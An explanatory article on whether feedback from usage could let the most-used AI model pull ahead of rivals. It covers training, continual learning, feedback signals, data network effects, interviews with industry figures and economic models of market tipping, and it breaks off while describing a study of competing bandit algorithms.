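# Compounding leads in AI: how feedback from usage could make the most-used model pull further ahead

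## How models are trained and what their makers can learn from use

A compounding lead is an advantage that grows by producing more of what created it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term usually refers to a loop in which people use a model, its maker trains on information about how the work went, the model improves, and the improvement attracts more use. The most-used model might then pull away from its rivals. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists data feedback loops among the features of the industry that could entrench its leaders. The economists Hagiu and Wright, who model such loops in *Data-enabled learning* (2021), think that people often exaggerate the lock-in they cause. The disagreement is partly about how companies build and update models, and partly about how to distinguish between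 advantages that look alike from the outside.

### From raw text to a released model

A language model is a neural network, a program that produces text through a very large number of simple calculations. The results depend on numbers called weights or parameters, and training means adjusting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the science, divides the work into stages that overlap in practice.

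Developers first pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. With text, the model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it makes a poor assistant. It may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

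Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller, chosen set of material. In supervised fine-tuning, that material is a set of examples to imitate, such as questions paired with good answers.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes attempts at a task, and an algorithm adjusts it toward the attempts that earned higher rewards. The rewards can come from people's preferences between answers or from automatic checks, which suit mathematics and programming. A coding assistant is a model that writes and repairs software for paying subscribers. During RL, for example, it might try to fix the same bug a hundred times and earn a reward for each attempt that passes the program's tests.

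Those attempts are on-policy data, meaning that the version of the model being trained produced them. Answers from an older version, a rival's model or a human programmer are off-policy. Customer conversations therefore become off-policy as soon as the company starts changing the model that took part in them.

The same distinction comes up in distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art model, but the method needs an existing teacher and so cannot directly advance the state of the art. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, used distillation to write twenty invented facts, one after another, into a small model. When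 the teacher composed the answers in advance, the student afterwards answered 13% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. When the student composed its own answers and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next word, the student answered 27% or 31% correctly, depending on the variant.

After training, the developer can release the model as open-weight or closed. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and train them further. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and sells access through an app or a programming interface. A closed model runs on computers that the developer controls or contracts for, so the developer can record how people use it if the terms of service allow. The developer gets no such record when someone else runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

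### Why a released model stops learning

Running a model does not change its weights. If a programmer tells a coding assistant that the company has dropped a software library, the assistant can take this into account for the rest of the session, because the correction is part of the text it is processing. The correction is lost in a new session unless the product saved a note of it.

Developers could update the weights after every such correction. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, give three reasons why they mostly don't: the cost of training infrastructure, the danger that the model forgets other things, and the need for a new round of evaluation and safety checks after each change. (The three work for a company that sells memory software, an alternative to updating weights, but the reasons are standard ones.)

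Engineers call the second problem catastrophic forgetting. When O'Neill and colleagues taught each of the twenty facts by repeating the same statement, the model ended up answering 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. The improvement depended on how they taught the *later* facts; varied examples for the earlier fact itself gave no clear protection. The model also retained traces of facts it could no longer answer questions about. When it failed every question about a fact taught by repetition, it typically still kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to the fact's own sentence. The experiment used small models and invented facts, most of which contradict common knowledge, so the percentages don't carry over to a commercial system. However,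 *CLaaS* (2026) cites earlier research in which forgetting got worse as language models grew.

The third problem may be the most expensive for a business. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main cost of continual learning is "loss of certification" rather than computing time. Between release and retirement, a model accumulates benchmark results, reviews by testers who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and outside approvals. These all apply to the exact set of numbers that makes up the model, so if those numbers change, strictly speaking nobody has tested the new version.

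A deployed model is therefore fixed only between releases. Developers collect feedback after release and fine-tune on it, and they connect models to databases of recent facts, but users normally get the resulting improvements in batches. With continual learning, a deployed model would keep gaining lasting skill from its work without waiting for the next release. *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces*, from the newsletter Gradient Flow, uses a broader definition that also covers systems that save memories or revise their own instructions, provided they check that each improvement doesn't make them worse at something else. By that definition, some continual learning has already arrived. The article predicts that routine weight updates will take longer and will begin in high-volume, high-value work with clear feedback.

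Memory can improve a model considerably without any change to its weights. Tablan and colleagues gave a model an external store of written rules, which it added to after each customer-service case in a simulated bank. When the model learned only whether each case had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times the baseline. When it saw the correct solution after a failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times the baseline. The test was easier than real use because the model saw the same 97 tasks four times and the feedback was never wrong, whereas real customers are less consistent.

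### What use reveals

Usage feedback is any information from real use that can train a model. Very little of it arrives as a formal rating. For the coding assistant, the main kinds are these:

| Signal | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether the user liked the answer | Why, and whether the answer deserved it |
| Choice between two answers | Which one the user prefers | Whether either was any good |
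| Retry or rephrased request | The first answer missed the mark | Whether the answer or the request was at fault |
| Edit or written correction | Where the answer went wrong, and often what would have been right | Whether other users would want the same change |
| Accepted code | The code looked good enough to keep | Whether it contains a bug that nobody has noticed |
| Finished task, with passing tests | A whole series of steps led to a working result | Which steps mattered, and what the tests failed to cover |
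| Abandoned task | The user stopped | Nearly everything else |

Companies can design products to collect more feedback from users. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, noted that chatbot makers had added rating buttons, choices between responses and ways to edit or bookmark an answer. Programming tools need fewer such features because they already get feedback from whether code compiles and whether a developer accepts a patch or rewrites it, as Gradient Flow points out.

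Ordinary conversations contain plenty of feedback, but it is messy. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 chatbot conversations. Later in the conversations, more than half of these messages contained feedback on the previous answer. Users rephrased the request, pointed out an error (with or without a correction) or asked for something missing. Praise was rare and could be misleading. In one of the two collections they studied, many of the prompts that led to praise came from people who were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and who praised it when it complied.

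A user's complaint can still point to a problem that the model would not have found alone. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to improve answers that real users had criticised. A larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without seeing the criticism and in 89% with it. For a small model, the figures were 26% and 53%. Another model scored the results, and its scores for these real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check, so the exact gains are uncertain. Seeing the criticism also helped when the researchers had planted the errors themselves, and in those cases the scores agreed much better with the human check.

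While preparing their data, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort critical feedback by whether it reflected a defect in the response or the user's taste. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, for example, is stating a preference rather than pointing out a mistake. The model judged 47.9% of the critical feedback relevant to all future users who ask the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its judgments. Roughly half of the critical feedback could therefore improve a model for everyone, while much of the rest could help only the user who gave it.

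### One customer's habits and everyone's model

Economists distinguish across-user learning, in which data from some customers improves the product for all of them, from within-user learning, in which data from one customer improves it only for that customer. Suppose thousands of programmers delete the same outdated command from a coding assistant's suggestions, and the next release stops suggesting it. All users benefit, including new subscribers. If the assistant instead records that one programmer likes long variable names, only that programmer benefits.

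Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, write both cases with nearly the same formula. The value of a product to a customer is

*s* + *f*(*N*),

where *s* is what the product would be worth without any learning, *N* is the amount of past custom from which the firm has learned, and *f* is a learning function that rises with *N* until more data adds nothing. In across-user learning, *N* counts all the customers whom the firm has served. In within-user learning it counts only the times the firm has served this particular customer, and for a newcomer it is zero.

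Across-user learning produces a data network effect, in which data from more users improves the product for everyone. An ordinary network effect requires no learning. A messaging app, for example, becomes more useful when friends join because they can talk to each other there. The coding assistant could also have an ordinary network effect if subscribers used it to exchange plug-ins, since each new plug-in writer would make it more useful to the others even if the model never changed. When users leave, a model that has trained on their corrections keeps the benefit, whereas a messaging app with no users left is worthless.

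Size brings other advantages that have nothing to do with feedback. Economies of scale mean that the average cost falls as output rises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a maker with ten million subscribers can spread that sum more thinly than one with a hundred thousand. Learning by doing, in its traditional sense, means that a firm's costs fall as it gains experience, as when engineers who have run the coding assistant for two years work out how to serve it with fewer chips. In either case, customers may notice a lower price but not better code. Hagiu and Wright stress that learning from customer data raises what people will pay for the product, while learning by doing lowers the cost of making it.

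Switching costs are what a customer loses by moving to a competitor, and within-user learning creates them as a by-product. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) describes how someone who leaves an AI assistant after years loses its tailored memory, and the new assistant has to learn the same preferences again. A right to transfer the history to another provider would reduce this loss but probably not eliminate it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the people who campaigned to keep OpenAI's model GPT-4o, found that users also become familiar with a particular model's behaviour. Because this familiarity is the user's own knowledge, it isn't part of the history they could export.

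People most often confuse these ideas when discussing memory features. In *The Memory Wars*, Brcic (2025) calls the growing value of an assistant that remembers its user "Network Effect 2.0" and invokes Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb about the number of possible connections in a network. But this value doesn't depend on other users. If the coding assistant keeps a file on one programmer's habits, that programmer has a reason to stay, but the model is no better for a second programmer. Hagiu and Wright argue in *Is knowledge power?* that such customisation helps a firm keep its existing customers but gives it no advantage in competing for new ones.

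The "user" in within-user learning may be a whole company. Hagiu's example is a business version of ChatGPT that improves as a firm's employees use it, while none of what it learns reaches the general model. Colleagues benefit from each other's corrections, but for the AI company this is still within-user learning because the customer is the firm.

An AI company can use some of the memory its model keeps for each user to help other users, but it has to build a system to do so. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that extracts reusable procedures from each user's history and puts them into a shared pool, without the user's personal preferences. On a coding test with four models, the user's own preferences raised scores from about 2 points out of 100 to between 57 and 77, in large part because the test checks whether a model follows instructions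 from earlier sessions. Sharing procedures added between 0.2 and 2.9 points to what each user's own memory had achieved. When the models could also consult other users' preferences, all four scored lower than with shared procedures alone. Sharing helped more with navigating websites, where it raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points in a test that gave users no experience of their own with the site.

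## The argument for a compounding lead, premise by premise

In *Satya Nadella*, a November 2025 interview with Microsoft's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described how one AI company might come to dominate the market. A person's value at work comes largely from years of experience in the job. Once a model can also learn on the job, copies of it could learn every job in the economy at once and, unlike people, merge what they learned. The company with the most widely deployed model would then have a feedback loop that Patel compared to an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical runaway process in which AI keeps improving itself.

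Nadella accepted the logic. If a single model were the most broadly deployed in the world, saw all the data and learned continuously, he said, "that's game set match and you shut shop." But he denied that the world looks like that. Developers already use several coding models, and he thought the market was becoming more divided by the day. Companies use different kinds of database for different purposes, and he expected them to do the same with AI. He thought continual learning would produce some network effects, but not in every domain, region and market segment, or in all categories at once.

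Microsoft rents computing power to customers who run many different models, so this answer suits Nadella. His evidence also came from the models of 2025, which did not learn on the job, whereas Patel was asking about models that would. Still, both men thought that a model with nearly all the use would win, though Nadella doubted that any model would get that much.

### Six premises

Patel put the loop most directly in August 2026. According to Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, if more people use the best model for more complicated work, and the model can keep what it learns from their feedback after a session ends, it will become smarter still. For this to give the leader a growing advantage, six things have to be true:

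1. Use yields training signal, which the maker can collect and combine into one model.
2. Users move to the better model.
3. Harder work goes to the better model.
4. Harder work teaches a model more than easy work does.
5. Extra feedback keeps improving a model that has already had a lot of it.
6. Rivals cannot get the same learning another way.

Suppose two coding assistants are almost equally good. Some programmers switch to the slightly better one, and those who subscribe to both use it for difficult fixes and the other for routine ones. Difficult fixes go wrong in ways that neither model's training covered, so the programmers' corrections contain more new information. The better assistant's maker trains on these corrections, and its next release is further ahead.

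None of this strictly requires continual learning, which would only shorten each turn of the loop from months to perhaps days.

The company needs its customers' permission to train on their sessions. Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who agree, especially for sessions of difficult and valuable work, and perhaps to keep their best models from those who refuse. The company also has to pool what it learns from different customers. It could update a private copy of the model for each customer. Patel admits that merging all these copies back into the main model may be harder, but he thinks developers will manage it eventually. Until they do, most of the benefit is within-user learning.

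Patel also predicts that continual learning will make it harder for users to switch models. At present, he points out, a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. He concludes that AI companies will be able to charge more when switching is harder. But customers of the second-best model would also find it harder to switch, so the leader would win them over more slowly. Patel doesn't discuss whether this would outweigh the improvement that continual learning could bring to the leader's model.

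### The strong conclusion and the weaker ones

If all six premises hold, a lead helps a company extend it, but the lead may still shrink. Whether it does depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one turn of the loop multiplies a lead. Suppose a coding assistant scores 10 points higher than its rival on some test, and the extra use this attracts puts its next release 11 points ahead. The loop gain is 1.1, and the lead grows. If the extra use only puts the next release 7 points ahead, the loop gain is 0.7 and the lead shrinks, even though users moved to the better model and their use helped improve it. The strong conclusion, that the most-used model pulls away for good, therefore requires the effects described in the premises to be large enough to keep the loop gain above 1.

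Some premises matter more than others. If the premises about harder work are false, the volume of use alone can still drive the loop, and a free chatbot with a billion users might have a bigger advantage than a coding assistant with a few million demanding ones. If extra feedback soon stops improving the model, rivals with fewer users will reach the same level later and the lead will close. If companies can't pool what they learn from different customers, each keeps its loyal customers but can't use what it learns from them to improve its general model.

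If rivals can copy the leader after a delay, its lead will probably last but not grow. Suppose everything the leader learns from its users reaches its competitors nine months later. The leader then stays nine months ahead for as long as it keeps its users. Customers might pay a lot for a model that is nine months ahead, but the market would not tip to one company.

A company could also gain a compounding lead in only one field. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, expects something like this. When Patel put the argument to him in November 2025, Sutskever predicted that different companies would occupy different niches. One might be much better at some complicated area of business, and another at litigation. Patel objected that a model able to learn like a person could learn every niche. Sutskever agreed, but said a company that had used a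 huge amount of computing power and built up a huge amount of experience in one niche would be hard to catch there, and others would prefer not to repeat the work. Patel replied that this assumes several companies get such a model at about the same time, and that if one gets it first, it can set a copy to learn each job before anyone else has started. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but said he had a strong intuition that things would go differently.

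Sutskever's reply supports much of Patel's case. If accumulated experience in litigation deters competitors, the leader in litigation has the kind of advantage Patel describes, on a smaller scale. The two differ over whether a company can have that advantage in every field at once.

The company that benefits from the feedback loop need not be the one that trained the model. Nadella warned in his interview that model makers may suffer a "winner's curse", in which they do the expensive research and then see their work become a commodity. He expects that a fairly capable open-weight model will always be available. A company that sells software built around a model, such as a coding tool, has the customers and their data, so it could train that open-weight model further and use it for most of its work. The tool's maker would then benefit from the loop, and the company whose model it used to rent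 would lose both the revenue and the feedback.

### The older argument about data moats

Investors were debating a version of this loop before ChatGPT existed. A film service with more viewers collects more data, which can improve its recommendations and attract still more viewers. People in the technology industry called such data a "moat", meaning a lasting defence against competitors. *The Empty Promise of Data Moats* (Casado and Lauten, 2019), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told founders not to rely on it.

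They reserved the term "network effect" for products whose users interact, so they counted most data network effects as effects of scale. More importantly, they claimed that data behaves in the opposite way to an ordinary economy of scale. As a collection grows, useful new examples become harder to find and more expensive to clean, and each one adds less because it overlaps with what the company already has. Data also goes out of date, and a larger collection takes more work to keep current.

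Their main example was a customer-support chatbot. Transcripts of past conversations quickly gave it answers to simple questions, such as where a package was. But most questions were messier, and customers asked many of them only once. Coverage levelled off at about 40% of what customers wanted, and collecting more data after that gave no advantage.

Casado and Lauten allowed for exceptions. A few points of accuracy can decide which cancer test doctors use, and the extra use may then supply the data to improve that test further. Some companies, such as credit bureaus, have data that almost nobody else can get. Rare cases matter much more for a self-driving car than for a program that completes sentences in emails.

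We can infer little about current models from the 40% ceiling. The 2019 chatbot could handle a question only if it resembled something in its collection, whereas a language model can often answer a question nobody has asked before, and can learn something from it that applies to other questions. But the same ability helps rivals, who need fewer examples of their own to become good.

From the New World's *Why You're Wrong About AI Data* extends the criticism to language models. The article argues that training on human ratings gave the first version of ChatGPT a real advantage, but that its release made its style of answer easier for competitors to copy, partly because people posted so many of its outputs online that they became part of the public training data. The article contrasts this with Facebook, whose existence makes it harder to build another Facebook.

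In June 2025, Patel (2025) wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for producing his podcast. He concluded that the models lacked a basic ability that human workers have, which he thought was learning on the job. His competitive argument came from imagining what would happen when a company built a model that could do this.

### Patel's case against runaway gains

A few weeks after the Nadella interview, Patel himself argued against the strong conclusion in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). He still expected continual learning to be the main source of improvement once AI had reached human level. He borrowed AI researcher Beren Millidge's picture of specialised agents that do jobs and bring what they have learned back to a "hive mind" model. But he doubted that the first company to build this would dominate the market.

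One reason was that continual learning would arrive gradually. Patel compared it to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 how powerful that ability could be, and developers were still improving it five years later. He expected the first products sold as continual learning in 2026 and human-level continual learning five to ten years after that. Others were more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In August 2026 Patel was still describing continual learning as something yet to come.

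He also expected other companies to copy the new feature soon and improve it slightly, because anyone who played with it could work out roughly how it had been built.

These two points are good reasons to doubt that the inventor of continual learning will win everything, but weaker reasons to doubt that the company with the most users will. A rival that reproduces the method still lacks the experience that the leader's model has gained with it. And if every company has the method, a company with three times as much use as a rival still gets three times as much feedback.

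Patel's point about diminishing returns applies to both. He wrote that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work, and the next thousand less. He doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed, and suspected that progress might follow a power law in the number of deployed copies. Under such a law, each tenfold increase in copies might cut a model's errors by, say, a fifth. The model of a company with ten million copies would then make a fifth fewer errors than that of a rival with one million, and this would still be true after both had grown a hundredfold. Having a hundred times as many copies as the rival would give the company nearly twice that advantage. The leader's relative advantage would last as long as it kept its share of use, but it would grow only if that share kept rising, and by less and less.

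Returns will diminish sooner in some jobs than in others. The millionth consulting slide deck probably resembles an earlier one. Usage data might stay useful for much longer in work where rare failures are very expensive, such as keeping a bank's payment system running.

Finally, Patel pointed out that people had expected earlier flywheels, including engagement with chatbots and synthetic data (training material that models generate), to produce a runaway leader. Instead, the three biggest companies kept changing places every month or so, with others close behind. Patel didn't know why, but suggested poached staff, rumours and reverse engineering as possible reasons. Someone who believes in compounding leads can reply that those flywheels were weak because models could not learn directly from work, but that is a prediction about a technology that companies have yet to deliver.

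In his August 2026 essay, Patel predicted that the returns to being ahead would accelerate "when deployment becomes part of training". He didn't retract or answer his December objections. The two essays are compatible if the returns accelerate without becoming a runaway.

### Whether models need practice in the real world

Diminishing returns help rivals less if developers can get even the first million examples only from people using their models. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this is true for most jobs. He is disputing a popular forecast that AI will automate AI research and soon afterwards surpass people at everything, with almost no experience outside the data centre.

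Reed thinks models become good at what they get to practise. They had an unusual chance to practise programming, because the internet contains an enormous amount of code, and code is the work itself. For most other work, the internet offers commentary and advice. He compares training on this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, meaning that nobody has published the step-by-step record of raising a round of start-up funding the way programmers publish code. More efficient learning doesn't help when the relevant data doesn't exist.

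Reed argues that simulation doesn't solve the problem either. A company without access to real results can't tell whether practice in a simulation has made its model better at the real task. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of software repair. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. He also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that some information, such as what customers will pay for, comes into existence only when people make choices in a market. A simulator therefore can't include it beforehand.

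Reed calls part of this a guess, and much of his support comes from analogies, including his own experience planning for a twelve-hour board game and then losing. If he is right, though, real use gives a company data that it can't buy or generate. That would strengthen the premises that use yields training signal and that rivals can't learn the same things elsewhere.

He still doesn't conclude that a single company will win. He suggests that AI companies may come to dominate one field at a time, perhaps by running their own businesses in it. He also thinks that organisations with records of real economic activity have more bargaining power than they realise. A manufacturer with decades of such records could license them to an AI company that has few users in manufacturing, which would shrink the leader's advantage there.

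Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is less convinced that models need to learn on the job. He told Patel in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, but that it might not be a barrier at all. He argued that ordinary training already gives models very broad skills, and that they can read days' worth of material at the start of a task. A programmer might take six months to learn a company's code, whereas a model can read it in one go. Patel objected that programmers have an unusually complete written record to read, and that he didn't know how many other jobs have one. If Amodei is right about most jobs, a company with few users could train a model about as good as the leader's, and usage feedback would contribute little.

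### One force among several

Even those who expect AI to become concentrated in a few companies don't base their argument on usage feedback. In *Dylan Patel*, a 2026 conversation with the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, Dwarkesh Patel began with economies of scale, because a company can spread the cost of training a skill across billions of sessions. He then turned to the shortage of computing power. A company with a slightly better model earns more from each chip, so it can charge a higher markup and outbid its rivals for chips. He mentioned learning from deployment last, and said only that it would matter if models came to learn that way. Dylan Patel added that the best model helps to build the next one, and said that "every force is screeching towards centralization".

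The other forces could widen a lead even if no company trained on customers' conversations. In his interview, Amodei described one such force, a slowly growing "snowball" from AI tools that speed up Anthropic's own programming. But he expected three or perhaps four leading companies, as in cloud computing, where the cost of entry keeps most competitors out. He said monopolies like Facebook's usually come from network effects. His forecast implies that data network effects in AI will be too weak to produce a monopoly.

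Some of these forces may also weaken the feedback loop. Dylan Patel expects the leading companies to devote a growing share of their computing power to research and a shrinking share to serving customers, since they gain more from building the next model than from selling access to the current one. They would then have less use to learn from, unless their total capacity grew fast enough to compensate. Companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves for months. Patel notes in *8 Predictions* that Anthropic used Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it in June. He argues that, with continual learning, such a delay would mean losing four months of experience, and a competitor that released a worse model earlier could use the time to catch up.

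## When feedback widens a lead and when the lead fades

Patel's best argument against a runaway leader was diminishing returns. But whether a lead grows also depends on how strongly users react to a difference in quality. A small model with invented numbers shows how the two interact.

### A small model of the loop

Two companies sell coding assistants under three rules:

- The quality of an assistant is *a* times the natural logarithm of its maker's data. Returns therefore diminish: going from ten million sessions to twenty million improves the assistant no more than going from one million to two million did.
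- The odds that a user picks one assistant over the other are the exponential of *b* times the gap in quality. A large *b* means that users react strongly to small differences.
- Data follows recent use. A company with 60% of this round's sessions has 60% of the data for training the next versions.

Suppose the leader has 60% of the use, so its odds are 1.5 to 1. If *a* is 2, its next version will be 2 × ln 1.5, or 0.81 points, better than its rival's. If *b* is 0.75, the new odds will be *e* to the power of 0.75 × 0.81, or 1.84 to 1, and the leader's share will rise to 65%. Over the next two rounds, it will rise to 71% and then 80%.

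Now suppose users pay less attention to quality, so *b* is only 0.25. A 60% share still makes the next version 0.81 points better, but the odds are just 1.22 to 1. The leader's share falls to 55%, then 53%.

Each round multiplies the logarithm of the leader's odds by the loop gain, *ab*. The lead widens when users react strongly, because the gain is then 1.5, and fades when they don't, because it is only 0.5. Returns to data diminish equally fast in both cases. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't rule out compounding, because strong reactions to small differences can outweigh them.

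The gain also depends on who gets the hard work and on what rivals can copy. Task sorting is the tendency of harder work to go to the better model. Leakage is the part of a leader's learning that rivals obtain without having its users. With *k* for task sorting and *m* for leakage, the loop gain becomes

*ab*(1 + *k*)(1 − *m*).

If *k* is 0.5, a 1.5-to-1 advantage in use gives the same training benefit as a 1.84-to-1 advantage would without task sorting, because the leader's sessions are more informative. If *m* is 0.4, leakage removes 40% of the logarithm of the data advantage. Suppose *ab* is 0.8, so the lead would fade if only the volume of use mattered. Task sorting of 0.5 raises the gain to 1.2, and the lead grows. Adding leakage of 0.4 reduces the gain to 0.72, so the lead fades again.

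The leader's share of use develops like this:

| Loop gain | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 0.72 | 60% | 57% | 55% | 54% | 53% | 52% |
| 1.2 | 60% | 62% | 64% | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 65% | 71% | 80% | 89% | 96% |

The formula assumes that leakage removes the same proportion of any advantage, large or small. If rivals instead obtained 40% of everything the leader collected, the leader could never have more than 2.5 times their data, however many users it had, so its lead would eventually stop growing even with a high gain.

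Feedback can greatly widen a lead even when the gain is below 1. Suppose a company's better research would earn it 55% of the market without feedback. With a gain of 0.72, feedback raises the company's share until it settles at 67%. This lead lasts as long as the company's research stays ahead, whereas a lead that came only from past use would fade.

The threshold is still 1 if companies keep all their old data. Mathematicians have studied a process in which balls land one at a time in bins, and the probability that the next ball lands in a bin with *n* balls is proportional to *n* to the power *p*. If the balls are customers and the bins are products, this is the small model with *p* in place of *ab* and with data that accumulates forever. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* summarizes the main results. When *p* is above 1, one bin ends up with all but a negligible fraction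 of the balls. When *p* is below 1, the shares even out. When *p* is exactly 1, the shares settle at a split that depends on chance. Chance early on can also decide which bin wins when *p* is above 1, but Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, adds that a bin with more than half the balls at a late stage will very probably keep its lead.

*Beyond Private or Public* (2025) reports a similar result from a model of the language-model market. When the parameter for data network effects is above 1, small early differences can tip the market to a single firm.

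### Whether learning runs out

In the small model, the leader never stops learning. If quality had a ceiling, the leader would reach it first, and its rival could then catch up.

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, assume that there is no ceiling. In their model, two firms offer a free service, such as a search engine, and take turns deciding how much to improve it. An improvement of size *x* costs

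*γx*²/2 + *αx*(1 − *D*),

where *D* is the firm's share of users in the previous period, *γ* is the general difficulty of innovating and *α* is the importance of data. A firm that had all the users escapes the second part of the cost, while a firm that had none pays it in full.

Users follow quality, so a slightly larger lead gives the leader more data and makes its next improvement cheaper. The leader then invests more, and its rival invests less. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that any small addition to the gap keeps growing by at least a fixed factor, which amounts to a loop gain above 1. The market therefore tips from almost any starting point. With the values in their illustrations (*α* = 0.4 and *γ* = 1), their formula implies that at most 6.5% of the range of possible starting gaps would leave both firms competitive for thirty periods.

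Once the rival has given up, the leader has little reason to improve its service. Its data would let it answer any comeback cheaply, so it can stop investing and collect the profits. Its lead in quality then stops growing, even though its lead in users is complete. This differs from Patel's picture of a model that keeps getting smarter. In a version where quality decays unless firms maintain it, the leader keeps investing, but not much.

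The firm behind fares better in older models of learning by doing, where costs can fall only to some minimum. The leader reaches that minimum first, but a rival that sells something every period eventually reaches it too, and the two then compete on equal terms. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that a ceiling on quality would let the firm behind catch up in the same way in their own model.

Whether AI has such a ceiling probably depends on the task. A model that transcribes clear speech can't do much better than getting every word right, but it is harder to imagine a model that manages a company having nothing left to learn.

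### Prices and expectations

In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, a firm that is behind can't win customers by cutting its price. A late entrant with the same technology as the incumbent needs more than half the market immediately after its first investment, or it will eventually lose all its market share. Hagiu and Wright's model is more favorable to entrants because firms set prices and can sell below cost to gain experience.

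All customers in their model are identical, so one firm wins all of them in each period. The entrant wins if its product, leaving aside anything learned from customers, is better than the incumbent's by at least

Δ = (1 − *δ*) × the sum of *δʲ* [*f*(*N* + *j*) − *f*(*n* + *j*)] over *j* = 0, 1, 2, …

Here *N* and *n* are the numbers of periods in which the incumbent and the entrant have already served customers, and *f* is what that experience adds to a product's value. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight that firms give to next period's profits compared with this period's. The formula compares two futures, one in which the incumbent always wins and one in which the entrant always wins, and averages the difference in what they would learn. (Hagiu and Wright also let each firm have its own learning function.)

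Suppose each period of experience adds one unit of value, up to a maximum of ten, and *δ* is 0.9. The incumbent has five periods of experience and the entrant has none. Experience currently makes the incumbent's product worth five units more, but Δ is only 2.8. An entrant whose basic product is three units better can therefore win, because its future profits justify charging early customers less than it costs to serve them. If both products had to be free, the entrant's basic product would need to be five units better.

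In Hagiu and Wright's model, whichever firm wins the first period wins all later ones, and does so more easily as it learns. The lead compounds partly by assumption, because customers are identical and so all choose the same firm. Their result about who wins is more informative. A firm with more data can lose to an entrant whose learning curve is steeper or keeps rising for longer. In the basic model, the winner is the firm that creates more total value over time.

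They pay particular attention to S-shaped learning curves, where the earliest data is almost useless, later data helps a lot and still later data adds nothing. On such a curve, a new training method that lets every firm reach the same results with less customer data could help either the incumbent or the entrant. If no firm has enough data for a useful product yet, the method favours the incumbent, which will reach the steep part of the curve first and can now do so sooner. If both firms are already on the steep part, the method favours the entrant, because the incumbent will reach the ceiling sooner and benefit from its lead for fewer periods.

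The kind of learning affects profits more than it affects who wins. If what the firms learn from each user improves the product only for that user, the condition for winning is the same, but the winner earns less. Customers foresee that they will come to depend on a product that adapts to them, so they insist on a better price before they start.

Someone who rents a coding assistant by the month can pick the best one today and switch if another overtakes it, without guessing what other customers will do. A company that builds its software around one model for several years does have to guess, because it wants the model that will improve most, and that depends on which one other customers choose. Hagiu and Wright show that the same problem can arise even when products are free and switching is allowed, if a product learns from both each customer's own use and other customers' use. A customer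 whose assistant will gradually adapt to them has reason to start with the one that other people's data will improve most.

Customers' expectations can protect an incumbent when products improve while customers are using them. In the numerical example, the entrant then needs an advantage of 2.6 units if customers coordinate on the better deal, but 3.2 if each customer expects the others to stay with the incumbent. When the entrant's advantage is between those two figures, the expectation that others will stay lets the incumbent win, although the entrant would create more value. Hagiu suggests that users may be more short-sighted about products that learn, because the feedback loop is "under the hood", and that this would also favour the incumbent.

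### How sharply users choose

In the small model, some users always pick the worse assistant. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) studies a market without such users. Its two firms face a multi-armed bandit, the standard problem of finding which of several slot machines pays best by playing them. For a search engine, the machines might be different ways of ranking results. In the simulations, the firms had ten machines to choose from. Each new user went to the firm with the better average over its last hundred outcomes, and only that firm learned from the visit.

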